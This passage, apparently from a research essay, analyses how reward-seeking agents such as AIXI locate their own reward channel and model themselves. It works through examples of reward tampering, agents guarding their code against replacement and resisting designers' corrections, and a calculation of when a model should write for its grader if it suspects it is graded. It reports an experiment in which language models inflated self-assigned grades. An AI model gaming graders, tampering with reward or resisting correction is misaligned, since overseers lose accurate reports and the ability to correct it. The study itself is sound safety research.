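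Perry also describes two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They could agree about every sentence in the book, as the two robots agree about the manual. Another of his examples is a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits still until he realizes that it is starting now. Similarly, if the script reads the score file only at noon, a robot that wants to type in a 10 has to know when it is noon.

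Perry's solution is to distinguish the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. Shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and they all check their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person. Similarly, both robots might be in the same state, each taking the red camera to be the source of its own reward. Both would then cover it, but only Robot 1 would gain. To predict what a robot will do, an observer needs to know which state it is in, but the wiring determines whether the plan will work.

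Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case of the problem. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of them he is. They already have all knowledge *de dicto*, or knowledge of what the world is like, so Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind, knowledge *de se*, or about oneself. He treats this as ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

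His distinction can be written down for the robots. Let *w* be the world that the manual describes. Both robots know that they are in *w*, but there are two positions they might occupy:

$$(w,\ \text{Robot 1}) \qquad (w,\ \text{Robot 2})$$

Anyone who has read the manual can predict that hanging a photograph in front of the red camera will raise Robot 1's reward and leave Robot 2's unchanged. A robot that does this and receives 0.9 therefore learns that it isn't Robot 2, but learns nothing new about *w*.

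Lewis extends the account to desires. Suppose some of the people lost in libraries find their way out and others don't. A lost man wants to be one of those who get out. He already lives in a world where some people do, so that can't be all he wants. A desire for reward works the same way. Both robots may know there will be a photograph in front of the red camera tomorrow, but this is good news only for Robot 1.

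The lost man is Rudolf Lingens, whom Lewis borrows from an earlier paper by Perry. Lingens has amnesia and is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Lewis compares the books to a map with no dot marking its own location. But Lingens can also see the shelves around him. If he reads that Rudolf Lingens is the only person in a place that looks like the one he sees, he can work out who and where he is.

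For a robot, watching its own reward serves the same purpose as looking at the shelves. Once a single test shows that its reward follows the red camera, the robot can look up the rest of its chain in the manual, including file 1 and the person in office 1. Lewis suggests that each of the two gods might be unable to tell which god he is because they see every part of their world equally well. A robot would be in a similar position if it received both robots' rewards and nothing distinguished its own from the other's.

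### Why AIXI gets the connection for free

AIXI can't be in the gods' position, because all its hypotheses are programs that output AIXI's own percepts. A program that only simulated the hall would not yet be a hypothesis. It would also need instructions for which robot moves when AIXI acts and which robot's inputs to print. Its length is then roughly

$$\ell(q) \approx \ell(\text{hall}) + \ell(\text{connection})$$

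If the connection names one of the two robots, choosing between them takes about one bit, or 3.6 bits with twelve robots. The programs for Robot 1 and Robot 2 start with equal weight, and AIXI discards one of them after trying the photograph. AIXI treats what Lewis would call two positions in one world as two ordinary hypotheses that make different predictions.

An installer might have crossed the cables, so that AIXI moves Robot 1's arm but receives Robot 2's reward. Some of AIXI's programs describe this arrangement too. If one of them remained consistent with AIXI's observations, AIXI would use Robot 1's arm to cover the blue camera, without having to decide which robot it was.

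The "reward" label on AIXI's input tape therefore determines which number AIXI tries to increase, but not which camera that number depends on. AIXI has to learn that from its percepts, as the robots do.

### Bridge hypotheses

An agent that thinks about physical objects, instead of programs that print its percepts, needs a separate belief to connect those objects to its percepts. Bensinger (2014) calls such a belief a bridge hypothesis in *Bridge Collapse*, one of a series of posts based on Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas. He imagines an agent, Cai, that sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow and thinks it lives in a grid of black, white and grey tiles. However good Cai's theory of the tiles is, Cai can't use it to predict the next colour without adding a rule such as "when the tile next to me is black, I see cyan."

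A cleaning robot might hold the physical hypothesis that the script sends the number in file 1 to the input port of Robot 1. Its bridge hypothesis would be that the number at that port is the reward the robot itself receives. Neither belief describes how the robot chooses its actions. However, a bridge hypothesis can also connect an agent's experiences to its own hardware, and it then begins to overlap with a self-model.

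An agent has to weigh the simplicity of its bridge against the simplicity of its physics. Cai might explain an irregular run of colours with a complicated law about how tiles change, or it might keep the law simple and suppose that grey tiles to its north look black. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, an agent could keep almost any theory of the world. A robot that received 0.9 with the photograph on the red camera could still believe it was Robot 2, if it supposed that a 0.6 at its port feels like a 0.9 whenever the photograph is there. A preference for simple bridges rules this out in practice.

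AIXI's own bridge is fixed. AIXI receives whatever number the environment program prints, and it can't consider any other relation between the program's output and its own input. Bensinger thinks this is inadequate for a physical agent, mainly because of what AIXI would fail to foresee about damage to its hardware. In the comments on his post, he also doubts that a deeply dualistic agent would recognize that editing its camera amounts to editing its own input, and suggests it might instead think it had found a way to rewrite reality.

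The mistake would be serious for the agent Bensinger discusses, which wants there to be paperclips. It might fill its camera's view with fake paperclips and believe that it had made real ones. The mistake matters much less for an agent that wants reward. The robot predicts a reward of 0.9 whether it thinks the photograph will change its input or clean the floor, so it hangs the photograph.

Wei Dai, who devised an approach called updateless decision theory, doubts that agents need bridge hypotheses at all. He starts from the fact that mathematics has physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. A decision procedure's output in a given situation is also a mathematical fact, so an agent that knows its own procedure can consider what would happen in every universe it cares about if the procedure gave one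 output or another. The agent finds itself wherever something in the universe depends on that output, without needing a special rule about experiences.

Yudkowsky replied that this might answer part of the problem, but that the agent would still need a way to identify the processes in a universe that are equivalent to itself. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says that updateless decision theory is the only candidate he knows for doing without bridges, but that he doesn't understand it well enough to judge. He argues that an ordinary learner without a bridge would collect observations but could never use them to revise its beliefs about the world. Such a robot could observe its reward rise to 0.9 without learning anything about which camera was its own.

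Even if Wei Dai is right, his proposal doesn't reduce the self-knowledge an agent needs. The agent no longer needs a belief about an input port, but it has to know its own decision procedure, which is much more demanding. Both robots in the hall would also be running this procedure, so the agent would be choosing for both at once. It could choose a policy such as "try the red camera first, and move the photograph if your reward doesn't change." Each robot would still have to look at its own reward to carry out the policy.

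### Language models and the missing photograph

A language model may have read thousands of pages about how graders score the answers of language models. Like the robots' manual, this is knowledge about the world. A model that wanted reward could use this knowledge to get it only if the model also believed that it was one of those models and that someone would grade its present answer. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, which includes both general knowledge about models and self-location.

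Language models usually find it harder to locate themselves than the robots do, because they don't observe their rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score goes to a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model can't try something and watch its reward change, so it has to rely on clues in the text, such as an artificial-looking task or a file of tests in the folder where it is working.

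The training algorithm automatically connects the reward to the right model, much as AIXI's definition does, because it adjusts the weights of the model that produced the answer. Training can therefore teach a model a habit that exploits its grader even if the model has no belief about whose grader it is. The model does need to believe that a grader is its own if it is to read about an unfamiliar one and plan to exploit it before any reward has reinforced the behaviour.

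In another of Lewis's examples, an insomniac knows that he will lie awake all night on 13–14 February, but at 3:49 a.m. he doesn't know what time it is. Likewise, a model might know that it will go through a million graded training episodes and many more ungraded conversations with users, but not know whether it is being graded now.

Suppose that 1 in 50 conversations of a certain sort is graded. Writing for the grader gains the model 0.3 if the conversation is graded, and loses it an average of 0.02 if it isn't, because some users complain and the complaints affect later scores. If *p* is the probability that the conversation is graded, a model that aims at reward should write for the grader when

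$$0.3\,p > 0.02\,(1-p)$$

The model should write for the grader when *p*, the probability that the conversation is graded, is more than 1/16, or about 6%. With no clues, *p* is 2%, so the model should answer honestly. But if it notices something five times as common in graded conversations as in others, the odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49, a probability of about 9%, and it should write for the grader. The model has learned more about which conversation it is in, but nothing new about graders or its own program.

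The distinction also affects how to read tests of situational awareness. A model that correctly identifies a transcript as coming from an evaluation shows that it can recognize evaluations. It might do equally well on transcripts of other models, so its answer doesn't show that it can tell when it is being evaluated itself. Asking "which company trained you?" comes closer to testing self-location, but a model can learn to recite the answer without using it for anything. It would be better evidence if a model changed its behaviour when a clue suggested that its own present answer would be graded, but not when the same clue concerned another model's answer. A trained habit could also produce this pattern, so researchers would need to try clues that the model had never met in training.

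### Is self-location a way of modelling oneself?

There is a good case that knowing which reward channel is one's own counts as self-knowledge. The belief "the red camera determines my reward" is about the agent, and as the sugar trail illustrates, no belief about the agent under some other description can replace it. Self-location can also turn other knowledge into a self-model. If the manual included Robot 1's program, a robot that learned it was Robot 1 would at once know its own program. Language models may be in this position, since developers publish descriptions of how they build and train them, and a model that has read such a description needs only to recognize itself in it.

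Self-location can also be very simple. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, describes Elwood, a soldier with amnesia who can't find himself on a list of soldiers, but when a nurse brings food, he knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put the food in. Perry calls this primitive self-knowledge and attributes it to animals as simple as snails. One chicken sees a kernel of corn in front of her and pecks, and another in the same state pecks at a different kernel. Each gets fed without having to work out which chicken she is.

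On Perry's account, one knows who one is only relative to some set of identified individuals. Elwood can pick himself out from the people in his hospital room but not from the names on the list. If he were unsure which person in the room he was, he could raise his arm and see whose arm went up, a suggestion Perry takes from Wittgenstein. The photograph test similarly lets a robot find out which of a set of cameras is its own.

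Self-location may not require a thought with "I" in it. Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that an agent generally doesn't have to take into account the relation between a word like "I" and what the word refers to when it acts. To hang the photograph, a robot has to allow for the distance between its arm and the camera, which is a different relation. Perry doesn't think that brains are full of mental indexicals either. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he still maintains that essential indexicals exist in the sense he gave the term in 1979, but adds that he never claimed they were essential to thought and action. An agent's connection to its reward can be built into the agent, as it is for AIXI and the chickens.

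If an engineer replaced Robot 1's program with a completely different one but left its ports, cables and stored beliefs unchanged, the robot's belief that its reward comes from the red camera would still be true. Any detailed beliefs it had about how it chooses its actions would be false. Self-location is therefore different from a self-model, because it is a belief about how the robot is connected to the building.

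## What an agent without a self-model cannot foresee

A robot can know that its reward comes from file 1, and exactly how to change that file, without knowing that a processor in its own chassis produces its plans. This ignorance doesn't matter if the robot only types a 10 into the file. But if it has to reach past the processor, it could damage it and lose all future reward, not knowing that it needs the processor to plan.

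### The anvil

Bensinger argued in 2014 that AIXI would be a poor model for a physical agent even with enough computing power to run it. In his example, people build AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem.

AIXI might know what anvils do to metal boxes and still be wrong about what it will perceive after one lands on it. Its hypotheses are programs that output percepts, and Bensinger says that none of them ever stops. AIXI therefore compares different things it might see after the anvil lands, without considering that it might see nothing. Bensinger argues that adding programs that stop wouldn't help much, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits, and AIXI has never experienced an end to its percepts, so it has no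 evidence to make up for the extra length.

If the instruction adds 12 bits, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of an otherwise identical program that keeps going. Even so, a small chance of death can deter an agent with a lot to lose. If AIXI expected a total reward of 60,000 from the rest of its existence, a 1 in 4,097 chance of losing it all would lower its expected reward by about 15, which might be more than the experiment is worth. But AIXI also considers programs in which something very good happens. Bensinger imagines it jumping off a cliff to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. Its designers could punish it for going near the edge, but it might notice that punishment comes only when somebody's hand is near the button, and go back when nobody is there.

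Bensinger also argues that AIXI will seize the circuit that registers its reward if it can, because it cares only about its inputs. He accepts that this is a problem for the designers but not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, whereas destroying itself would be one. He adds that AIXI has no reason to improve itself. It may know that the room contains a computer and that a faster chip would fit it, but it doesn't connect that computer with its own thinking. An agent with all three failings would want to control its reward but might not survive the attempt.

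### Damage as a different environment

An AIXI specialist, whose anonymous reply Bensinger posted, rejected most of this. The specialist agreed that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but said that people can't either. An agent can still learn how its percepts depend on what it has done and seen so far. On this view, death needs no special treatment, because receiving nothing is the same as receiving a black image and a fixed, low reward forever, which a program can output. AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that this was a bad idea, but any learner runs that risk, which "does not depend on knowing one's own algorithm."

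The specialist's argument also covers some kinds of damage. Suppose that from cycle 718 onward, a fault swaps two of the robot's commands, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. Let $\mu(e \mid a)$ be the probability of percept *e* after action *a* in the original environment, and let *f* describe what the fault does to each action. AIXI then faces the environment

$$\mu_f(e \mid a) = \mu(e \mid f(a))$$

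If $\mu$ and *f* are both computable, then $\mu_f$ is too, so AIXI's hypotheses have included this environment from the start. When AIXI sees the wrong arm move, it concludes that its commands now have different effects and adjusts. It can adjust to a camera fault in the same way. No program could describe an uncomputable distortion, so neither AIXI nor any agent that runs on an ordinary computer could model one.

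This answer works well for anything that happens to an action after AIXI has chosen it, or to a percept before AIXI receives it. It doesn't cover damage to the process that chooses the action. The specialist assumes that AIXI runs on a chip that always carries out its rule correctly, but the anvil lands on that chip.

Agents with self-models can destroy themselves too, as the specialist rightly says. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to end up doing as well as possible in every environment they think possible. Such an agent can never stop trying things, because it might have missed something better. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent eventually either causes each conceivable event, including its own destruction, or becomes unable to cause it.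 The theorem applies even if the agent understands its own program. AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, so it has no such guarantee of success, which the specialist considers an advantage.

### Watching itself act

Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on variants of AIXI, reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil. For much of history, people believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they mostly got along fine. Hutter expects an agent to learn about itself by watching itself act. Someone writing a note can see their hand, the pen and the words. AIXI could likewise watch the robot's arm respond to its commands and build a model of the robot's hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces the commands.

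People have another advantage in that injuries hurt. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, so human experience doesn't show that an agent could avoid damaging itself without some equivalent of pain. Designers could supply an equivalent by lowering the reward whenever the robot's body was in danger.

Wyeth and Hutter traced their disagreement to how AIXI treats past actions it would not have chosen. Wyeth compares the usual version of AIXI to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence of how well the new player will do. If electrodes in AIXI's hardware made it choose badly for an hour, it would afterwards plan as though someone else had chosen those actions, and would expect to choose well from then on.

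*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, hardened AIXI, ignores the record of its actions and uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at every step. If the robot's camera showed its arm doing something else, hardened AIXI attributes the difference to the room. It can learn to stay out, and it can infer from minor interference that an anvil would interfere with its actions permanently.

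Hardened AIXI still doesn't believe that a processor makes its choices. It believes that something in the world can come between its choices and its movements, which is much like knowing that something can come between a camera and a score. But it can learn this only after surviving some damage.

Ordinary learning algorithms also differ in how they respond when something changes their actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common algorithms learn in the long run. Some ignore the changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their reward. A developer's choice of algorithm can therefore affect whether an agent learns to avoid damaging itself and whether it learns to avoid interruption by a supervisor.

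### How AIXI estimates its chance of dying

Bensinger was not quite right that AIXI never considers an end to its percepts. Some of its programs compute forever without printing the next one. When AIXI adds up the probabilities of everything it might receive next, the total can therefore be less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. With *h* for the history so far and $\xi$ for AIXI's combined prediction, the estimate is

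$$L_\xi(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)$$

If the probabilities add up to 0.97, AIXI behaves as if action *a* had a 3% chance of killing it.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore doesn't need a concept of death to avoid it. Whether it avoids death depends on the range of its rewards, which they show for AI$\mu$, an agent that knows its true environment from the start. If its rewards are never negative and it has some way of getting more than 0, it will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If its rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever it can, because 0 is then the best it can get. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once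 it was capable of doing so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would bring its own risks.

AIXI can learn about its environment only from steps it survives. Suppose that every step carries a 10% risk of death, and that AIXI initially gives equal probability to the true hypothesis and to one that is identical except that nothing is fatal. If it survives 20 steps, the odds of the true hypothesis fall to $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12 to 1. AIXI then gives the true hypothesis a probability of about 11%, though the next step is as dangerous as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it actually takes, even in a dangerous environment. They prove the gradual shift toward the safe hypothesis for a wider class of learning agents, but the convergence to zero only for AIXI.

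The theorem doesn't apply to actions that AIXI avoids. If AIXI has never jumped off a certain cliff, it has no evidence that jumping is safe and can keep believing that the jump would kill it. But a robot that had opened its chassis 20 times without an accident would tend to underestimate the danger of doing so again.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. It comes from programs that stall, and they know of no strong argument that these programs tend to stall where a physical agent would die. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next and judging each plan by its worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation.

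Interpreting the missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices if the lowest possible reward is higher than 0. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends first. The first reward counts at half its value, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always gambling is worth 2/3 if an ending means death, with a reward of 0 from then on, but 4/3 if ignorance means assuming the lowest possible reward, which is 1 here. The agent's willingness to risk an ending therefore depends on how its designers interpret the missing probability, not on anything it has learned about its body.

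### Reaching for the wire

Suppose the robot's reward arrives on a wire inside its chassis, next to its processor. The robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step for cleaning. If it clips a battery to the wire, it will receive 1 per step from then on, but there is a 50% chance that its tool will slip and destroy the processor, which will end all reward. The expected reward is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for attempting this and 60 for cleaning, so the robot should clean.

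A robot that believes the processor has no bearing on its future instead expects to lose one step's reward if it slips, and then to try again. With a success rate of one half, it expects to fail once on average, so it values the attempt at about 99.

Let *b* be the robot's probability that breaking the processor would end everything. If the first attempt slips and the robot turns out to be able to carry on, it expects about 98 more. The attempt then seems to be worth

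$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5\,(1-b) \times 98 = 99 - 49b$$

| Probability that a broken processor ends all reward | Apparent value of reaching for the wire | Value of cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0 | 60 |
| 50% | 74.5 | 60 |
| 80% | 59.8 | 60 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 60 |

The robot leaves the wire alone only if it is about 80% sure that it depends on its processor. A correct model of the wire isn't enough, because the robot puts its tool there in the expectation of more reward.

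AIXI could reach 80% without believing that the processor does its thinking. In one of its programs, the commands on the action tape move the arm directly. In another, they pass through the processor, so the arm stops moving if the processor breaks. Both programs fit everything AIXI has seen while the processor was working. If AIXI has watched other robots stop moving when their processors broke, a program with one rule for all robots may well be shorter than one that makes an exception for AIXI's own. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would learn from the deaths of other agents, because it doesn't think of itself as one of them. The specialist's argument suggests that it wouldn't have to, as long as it predicted its own percepts correctly.

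Partial damage is harder to predict. Suppose the slip leaves the processor running but scrambles the memory where the robot stores what it has learned. The robot would keep acting, but less well. AIXI's rule assumes that AIXI will choose the best available action at every later step, so AIXI can predict the decline only with a program in which its commands stop having any effect and something else moves the arm. To get the details right, that program would have to simulate the damaged processor. AIXI would then have a detailed model of the machinery behind its future behaviour, but would treat it as an outside object that had taken control of its body.

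### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to give AIXI a self-model is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI treats its history of actions and percepts as one sequence that a single program might have produced. The paper's theorems are about this agent's predictions and don't show that standard AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

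No program can carry out the rule that selects joint AIXI's actions, so none of its hypotheses can produce what it is trying to predict. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can spoil its predictions about even the simplest environment, in which each percept is a copy of the latest action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this copying rule, whereas standard AIXI learns it. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave random environments as an open problem.

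Other researchers avoid the difficulty with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that the agent and the programs it considers can all consult. This lets an agent be one of its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle to define agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. These agents can form consistent predictions about one another and treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

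This kind of self-model can remove a reason to tamper. Suppose two identical cleaning robots each earn 0.6 for honest work. A robot that tampers alone receives 0.9, but if both tamper, people notice and neither receives anything. If a robot assumes the other has a 20% chance of tampering regardless of its own choice, it expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from tampering, so it tampers. If it recognizes that the other robot runs the same program and will probably make the same choice, it expects almost nothing from tampering, so it cleans instead. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what another agent will do. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should when the agents are similar.

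### When the environment can rewrite the agent's code

Using the delusion box posed no risk to the agents that had one, because nothing could access their code. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it at every step. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. Each action also includes the agent's proposal for its next code, and each observation includes the code that will actually run next.

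The agent's equations have to change too. In place of the value of the best available next action, they now contain the term

$$v_t\big(h',\, c(h')\big)$$

where *h′* is the history including the latest observation, *c* is the code that the environment has returned, and *c(h′)* is the action that this code would choose. To evaluate a plan, the agent must therefore work out how each possible replacement for its code would behave. It now has a self-model, because it predicts the computation that will select its later actions.

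Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its code is the original and 0 otherwise. According to Statement 6, the two behave identically under these conditions:

- The environment can replace the agent's code only with one particular program, the "simpleton," and with no other.
- The simpleton always chooses the same action and makes the delusion box output zero, so its reward is always 0.
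- The agent can fake its reward and still see everything that the inner environment outputs.
- The agent already knows its true environment.

The reinforcement learner sets its own reward to 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. For this agent, maximizing reward is therefore the same as surviving.

This threat gives an agent that uses the box a preference among ordinary actions, which it didn't have before. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left. If it stands idle, there is a 2% chance after each step that the environment will replace its code. If it guards the computer, the chance is 0.1%. It can expect about 43 steps of full reward if it stands idle and 95 if it guards the computer. Guarding the computer loses it no reward, because the box supplies the reward whatever else the agent does.

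The result depends heavily on its conditions. If the replacement program also set the box to output a reward of 1, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. Ring and Orseau think the result has broader implications for real agents, and that an agent that had to learn its environment would come to behave similarly, but they don't prove either claim.

A desire to survive can also stop an agent from learning. In Statement 5, the environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that this will happen, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

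The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to use the box, but they may need real observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might seek safety first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but they argue in Statement 7 that it isn't equivalent to a survival agent, since it doesn't learn anything just by staying intact.

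### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent might also rewrite itself on purpose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action both affects the world and selects the policy or utility function they will use next. It defines hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents, which evaluate such changes differently.

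In one example, a chess program plays through a text interface with a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose it has ten games left and expects to win six. After the change, it would have no reason to choose good moves and would win one game in twenty.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its later moves will come from | Value of the command | Value of playing on |
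|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its current or its later policy | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 0.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent types in the command that changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for such an agent. It doesn't need to predict how it will play afterwards, because every outcome will count as a success.

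The ignorant agent doesn't want the new utility function, but it sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it might do either. The anvil problem is a special case of this. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents designed as if they stood outside the world are typically ignorant in this sense and may damage their own circuits by accident. A self-model doesn't necessarily help, because an agent could model its own code perfectly and still rank its plans by the ignorant agent's formula.

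The realistic agent refuses the command because it foresees that it would start losing. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. But like the agent that went on collecting rocks, it will resist correction. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring if its designers made it explore more than was good for its expected utility.

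The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how. It covers only changes to the agent's policy and utility function. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to get high reward without winning. Like a Gödel machine, a realistic agent that wants reward still has a reason to falsify that reward.

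### Starting a plan that one might not finish

An agent that plans several steps ahead doesn't have to assume, as AIXI does, that it will always choose well later. Wyeth gives the example of an agent on an island that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island, but could choose to sink once it is in the water. An agent like AIXI assumes that it will swim, so it jumps in. An agent that predicts its own actions may be unsure that it will swim, and may therefore stay on the shore and never learn whether it would have.

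The same doubt can prevent a reward intervention. Suppose the robot has to unplug its reward cable in one step and connect a substitute in the next. It has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by cleaning, for a total of 60. If it finishes the swap, it loses the reward for two steps and then receives 1 per step for the other 98. If it stops halfway, it receives nothing. It should start only if its chance of finishing is more than 60/98, or about 61%.

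AIXI puts the chance that it will follow through at 100%, apart from any obstacles in its environment. This saves it from needless doubt. But suppose the cable is in one of Wyeth's radioactive rooms, where the robot's true chance of following through is 30%. Starting is then worth only about 29, less than half what the robot would get from cleaning. A robot that predicted its own behaviour could learn from its record in such rooms and leave the cable alone. As Wyeth observes, an agent that assumes its own future cooperation can't also reason about the world corrupting its choices.

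Self-AIXI predicts its own actions and chooses the next step that is best given what it expects to do afterwards. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people also plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. It is hard to guarantee that such an agent will do well. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the original argument for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by having the agent occasionally act at random. With this change, the agent on the island would sometimes fall into the water by chance and discover that it can swim. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that mostly trusts itself will do nearly as well as possible, but later marked the proof as broken.

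Typing a 10 into a score file takes one step, so the robot can predict that doing so will earn a high reward without any view about its later choices. Interventions that take several steps require a view about the agent's later choices, though this can be an assumption that the designers built in. The table lists kinds of self-knowledge in roughly increasing order, starting with none.

| What the agent has | What it can do to its reward | What it can do to protect its reward |
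|---|---|---|
| A habit that reward has reinforced, with no channel model | Repeat an intervention that has worked before | Repeat whatever has kept the reward coming |
| A channel model | Plan to change a link when there is only one chain, or change the same link in every chain | Guard or repair the link, and keep people away from it |
| Self-location as well | Pick out its own chain from several | Guard its own chain and ignore the others |
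| A model of its processor as an object that its actions and rewards depend on | Reach for links inside its chassis and weigh the risk of breaking itself | Avoid anvils and keep its computer running |
| Predictions of its own later choices, including how damage would change them | Judge whether it will finish an intervention that takes many steps | Stay away from anything that would corrupt its choices |
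| A model of its own code and of what each rewrite would do | Rewrite its reward function or policy deliberately | Reject rewrites that would defeat its current goal, including its designers' corrections |

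## Evidence from language models and other built systems

A robot that keeps typing a 10 into its score file may believe that the file determines its reward, or it may have typed there once by accident, received a high reward and acquired a habit. The design shows which explanation is right for AIXI and for the agents in AIXIjs, whose planner was given the blue tile's effect from the start. With a trained neural network, researchers have to find out by experiment, and some of the clearest cases of reward intervention require no beliefs about the reward channel.

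### Models that set their own grades

Africa and Ting gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control over the last link before the reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. They trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- Control: the model answered, and an external check of the answer set the reward.
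- Honest: the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external check still set the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade was its reward.

On summarization, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Control. The average grade exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Part of the 0.55 may come from the quality measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary and gives low scores even to decent summaries. But both conditions used that measure, so it doesn't explain why the gap was larger when the grade set the reward. On film reviews, the gap under Selfgrade was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right, so a model can learn a task and exploit its grader at the same time.

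The training algorithm, REINFORCE, is enough to explain the inflation. After each round, it changes the model's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y, g)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is a running average of recent rewards, and $\pi_\theta(y,g)$ is the probability that the model gives answer *y* and grade *g*. Suppose *b* is 0.6. If the model gives itself a 0.9, the factor *r* − *b* is +0.3, and the update makes that grade more likely. If it gives itself a 0.4, the factor is −0.2, and the grade becomes less likely. The model doesn't have to predict anything. The same factor applies to the answer, so a bad summary that precedes a 0.9 also becomes more likely, which may be why the summaries were so poor.

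The prompts are further evidence that the models didn't need a channel model. Honest and Selfgrade used identical prompts and differed only in their updates, so a model couldn't tell from the prompt whether its grade counted. A model might have come to believe during training that high grades are rewarded, but the results can be explained without such a belief, and the experiment didn't test for a self-model.

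Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when they don't set its reward, because it expects good grades to influence whether people deploy it. Such a model would need a belief about what people do with the grades, which the two small models didn't need.

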